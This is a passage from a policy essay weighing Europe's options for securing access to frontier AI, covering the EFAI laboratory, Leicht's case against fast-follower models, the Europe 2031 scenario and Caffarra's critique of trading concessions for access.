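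Europe is buying something much smaller. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing capacity with private money to create a non-profit research laboratory. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027. If that funding has to last five years, it comes to roughly €200 million a year, less than a five-hundredth of Leicht's budget. The laboratory may do good research, but it can't be relied on to replace Claude.

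### Leicht's dilemma about followers

Leicht rejects the options between importing AI and building at the frontier, particularly the "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders, as the Chinese companies and Mistral have tried to do. If American models remain available, he argues, a country does better to import them and spend its money on using them well. If the US government cuts off access, a second-best model won't be enough, because the best systems will have become essential to the economy and to security. Followers would also find it harder to keep up once they could no longer see or distil the leading models.

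The argument leaves out temporary cut-offs like the one in June 2026, when two models were unavailable for eighteen days. During a short cut-off, a country needs a substitute only until access returns. A model three months behind the frontier is adequate for that, and the country could run one from downloaded weights instead of building its own. Short cut-offs therefore justify keeping a reserve, but they do little to justify paying for a national developer.

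How much a follower helps in a partial cut-off depends on the form the cut-off takes. If a country gets each new model late, a follower helps only if it trails the frontier by less than the delay. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, the first restricted version of the model, according to the US Studies Centre. Open-weight models are about three months behind in general and six to seven in cybersecurity, so a follower like them would not have helped. If providers instead limit how much computing they sell, a follower can take over some tasks and leave the scarce capacity for others. For example, if American providers halved the amount of computing they sold to Europe, hospitals could use a European or downloaded model for patient notes and leave the American capacity to people hunting for software flaws. This would work only if Europe had its own chips to run the follower on.

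Many essential tasks do not need the best model, even if the cut-off is permanent. Leicht calls a follower model inadequate by comparison with the frontier, but a hospital that has lost its American model has to compare the follower with doing the work by hand. Leicht could reply that rivals who keep their frontier models would pull ahead. That is a serious concern for a bank or a software company, but less so for a tax office.

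His case is strongest in cyber security. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

Leicht concedes that followers slightly weaken the American developers' bargaining position, give governments secure models for work that doesn't need the frontier, and can be trained on data that a ministry or company won't share. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy and objects only to a large public project. On this reading, the dilemma is a good argument against spending tens of billions on a model meant to replace the frontier, but a weak one against spending a few hundred million on the ability to run someone else's model.

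### Europe 2031 and the price of access

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) presents a more alarming view of the stakes. Published on 11 June, the day before the order against Anthropic, it sets out a fictional scenario by eight authors in which Europe fails to prepare. In 2027 a powerful open-source model sets off a wave of ransomware, and the organisations that switched to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open-source frontier models. In 2029 Washington starts rationing AI by country, which halves most European countries' allocations from American cloud companies. European firms fall behind and foreigners buy them. By 2031 the United States demands control of ASML, the last thing Europe has to bargain with.

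Europe 2031 calls the present European response "ten to a hundred times too small" and proposes tens of gigawatts of data centres, built partly with American companies under European jurisdiction and in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote it, says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that if compute becomes very scarce, American providers will have little reason to keep serving Europe at all, since they can sell everything they have elsewhere.

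In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects that Europeans are being told to give "pretty much anything" for frontier access, starting with cheap energy and fast permits for American cloud companies. She accepts that Europe needs more compute, but asks why those companies should build it when open-weight models have narrowed the gap with frontier models. She equally opposes a later proposal by Leicht, under which America would supply the models and European industry the factories and data. Bargaining power depends on outside options, and a manufacturer that has built one American model into all its systems no longer has any. She does not expect a contract to protect it for long.

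Caffarra is right that the price needs a limit, though "pretty much anything" is somewhat unfair to Europe 2031, which attaches conditions to the data centres and proposes screening foreign takeovers. The insurance test provides a limit. If a three-month cut-off would cost Europe 1 percent of its output while it lasted, and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, a perfect guarantee against it is worth at most €2.25 billion a year. If Europe had a reserve that halved the loss, the guarantee would be worth half as much, so a reserve would also strengthen Europe's position in negotiations over access.

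Her argument depends heavily on open-weight models staying available and good. Europe 2031 assumes the opposite from 2027 on, and if that is right, the outside option she relies on would slowly disappear. In *europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner describes two mistakes: dismissing a dangerous scenario that is real, and committing to one that isn't. She complains that Europe 2031 dramatises only the first. A country would have made the second if it gave American companies decades of cheap electricity in exchange for access it could have had anyway.

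### What divides the four answers

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a long cut-off is. No US ally has lost frontier AI for months in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but that record is too short to settle the question. If the chance of a long cut-off were 20 percent a year, there would still be about a 41 percent chance of four years without one. People who favour adoption tend to trust American commercial interests to prevent a cut-off, while Leicht thinks those interests no longer constrain the administration. A reserve for essential services is cheap enough to make sense even if the chance is a few percent, but the frontier laboratory makes sense only if the chance is much higher.

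They also disagree about **how much the frontier matters**. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think cheap models limit what the leaders can charge, noting that in May a popular Chinese model cost $1.15 per million tokens of output and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Those prices could equally suggest that the limit is weak, because many customers paid more than twenty times as much for the better model. Many of those customers were probably programmers, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo think coding is a small and unusual part of the economy. A government could test how much the frontier matters to its own services by giving staff an older model for a month and measuring what changed.

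**Whether the gap with the frontier grows** matters most for the two middle answers. Someone who had co-written an earlier plan for a publicly funded European laboratory replied to Garicano and Saa-Requejo that Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing an American government evaluation from May. The Kimi models released since then have stayed within a few months of the frontier on public tests. If that lasts, a reserve built on downloaded weights will keep most of its value. If the gap widens to a year or two, both the reserve and the domestic follower will lose value for demanding work, and the price of catching up will rise. A country would then have to choose between bargaining for access and something like the $500 billion project. Leicht expects the gap to widen but still recommends bargaining, because he does not believe anyone will pay for the project.
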